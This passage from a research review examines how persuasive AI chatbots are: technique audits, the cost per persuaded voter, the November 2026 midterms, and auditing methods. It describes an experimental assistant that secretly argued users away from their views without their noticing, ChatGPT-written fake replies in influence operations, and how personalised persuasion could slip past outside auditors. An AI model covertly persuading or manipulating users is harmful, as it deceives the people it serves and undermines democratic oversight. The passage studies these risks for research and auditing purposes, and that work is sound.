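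Another model checked the chatbots' replies against a list of 40 techniques. In conversations without an instruction to persuade, all but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 69 per cent of replies, followed by framing (presenting a matter in a particular light), in 34 per cent. Reflective thinking, encouragement, evidence and appeals to positive emotion came next. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53 per cent of replies, compared with 20 per cent overall.

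The researchers also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63 per cent of these contained any of the techniques, and 23 per cent contained a logical appeal. People used negative emotion and stories from non-experts more often.

A rate of almost 100 per cent mostly shows how broad the list of techniques is. Logical appeal was most common, at 82 per cent, in answers to requests for simple explanations, where there is often no disputed opinion to change. An explanation of why the sky is blue, for example, gives reasons but is hardly an attempt to persuade. Longer replies also have more room for a technique to appear. The audit had no human users and did not measure opinions, so it can't show whether the techniques influenced anybody.

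The audit shows that models give reasons and evidence by default, which is the style that worked best in the British opinion experiments. The mix of techniques also varied more with the topic than with how the simulated user behaved. If this holds for real users, ordinary chatbots adjust their style more to the topic than to the person.

### The price of a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a campaign would have to spend to persuade a voter, including the cost of getting the voter's attention. In its survey experiments, conversations with Claude and campaign videos persuaded people about equally well. One month later, each had raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 5 percentage points.

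They then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. In one version they offered a dollar for taking part. The advert reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, or 0.9 per cent, wrote at least two messages. The often repeated claim that only 73 of 8,000 people would discuss politics with an AI comes from this result. The result shows how few people responded to one advert, not how many would talk politics with a chatbot they already use.

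The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of those reached who change their minds.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

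For the chatbots, "reached" means the person wrote at least one message. If the campaign counted only people who wrote two, the dollar offer would cost about $73 per persuaded voter instead of $53.

The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation persuades as well in real life as in a survey, but that a video advert keeps just 1 per cent of its survey effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess, 14 per cent, would bring the cost of the adverts down to about $7 per voter. Adverts become cheaper than every chatbot method once they keep slightly more than 2 per cent of their effect. The researchers acknowledge these assumptions, and they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people in the paid surveys did.

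Newer models have made the conversations more persuasive, but this does not make more people answer the advert. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven more recent models on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the cost per voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

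The study also used the information instruction from the British research. Overall, the models were no more persuasive with it than with a plain instruction, and GPT-4.1 was much less persuasive, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1 with the plain instruction. A campaign could not assume that asking for more facts would make every model more persuasive.

### The dispute over missing effects

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) found that AI is more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for the results one might expect if every campaign has access to such a persuader, and found none.

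Much of his evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. One campaign sent voters chatbot text messages, and 1.7 per cent of those it targeted responded. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

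The adverts are poor evidence about conversation because they are videos, and viewers can't converse with them. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. The influence operations include only those that OpenAI caught, which may have been clumsier than the ones it missed. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns change public opinion.

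The text-message figure is more informative. If the 1.7 per cent who responded were as easy to persuade as Chen and colleagues assume, 5 in 100 of them would change their minds. The campaign would then gain 85 votes for every 100,000 people it contacted, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small to detect in an election where the polls were off by four points. The election results are therefore evidence against large effects, but we can't tell from them whether the chatbots had a small effect or none.

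Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, explains why strong laboratory results might not hold elsewhere. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, whereas getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is even harder. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may hold their opinions less firmly, and that they trust the chatbot by default. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend to the wider world, but stresses how hard it is to measure AI's persuasive ability.

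The eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive assistant suggests that lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who actually encountered the assistant's arguments by dividing the average effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share who did:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

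### Small effects across many users

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy adverts to start conversations. Huxiu argues that even a small gain in persuasion could give a platform great power if people use it for search, shopping and politics, but adds that fears about new media have often proved exaggerated. Chen, Kalla and Le also warn about malicious actors who gain control of systems that people rely on for political information.

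In the covert experiment, eight weeks of persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), though the true effect may be zero. If a third of voters used such an assistant and it always argued for the same side, a 1-point effect would change the overall vote by a third of a point, which could decide a very close referendum. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on issues where people have firmer views.

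Opportunities for political persuasion are also scarce. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Politics, policy and social issues, broadly defined, accounted for 5.75 per cent of them. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent, and requests for advice on how to vote in 0.01 per cent. On a service with a hundred million conversations a week, 0.51 per cent would still be about half a million conversations involving elections or voting.

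The experiment suggests that even a restrained assistant has difficulty influencing users without their noticing. Its users rated it as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary version rated theirs (differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages during the experiment, so a company watching only its usage figures might have seen no drawback.

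Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and look for a political change in its answers. Personalisation would make this harder. Their assistant opposed each user's view, so an auditor using an account with no history might have noticed nothing. Auditors would need accounts with different known opinions, and would have to ask about everyday matters like household budgets as well as policy.

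### What platform records could show

AI companies' records could show some things that surveys can't, such as how often people raise politics, whether a chatbot with a memory gives different answers to people with different views, and whether people leave when a chatbot starts to argue. They could also show which techniques a chatbot uses on each subject and whether these change as someone keeps using it.

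Records of conversations don't show what people believe. Someone who types "good point" may be convinced, polite or keen to finish, and someone who stops replying may change their mind the next day. Comparing users doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from that of long use, because people whose chatbot knows a lot about them are mostly people who have used it a great deal. Nor does it separate either effect from whatever made those people heavy users. The effect of style is just as hard to isolate, because a new version of a model changes its wording, knowledge and length of reply at once.

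A company could separate these causes by randomly switching off memory for some users, or randomly varying how many facts the chatbot gives, and then asking both groups for their opinions in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot. But most users would never discuss the policy in question. If personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, as in the British study, but only 5 per cent of users discussed the policy, the average difference across all users would be about 0.02 points. Detecting an effect one-twentieth the size requires 400 times as many people, so the 12,200 people per group calculated earlier would become nearly 5 million per group.

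The company could avoid this by waiting until a user raises the policy before randomly deciding whether the chatbot may use what it knows about them. Everyone compared would have chosen to start the conversation, and about 12,200 people per group would again be enough if they all answered the survey. To avoid repeating what happened in Zurich, the company would have to ask users in advance to consent to such experiments, and those who agree may not be typical users.
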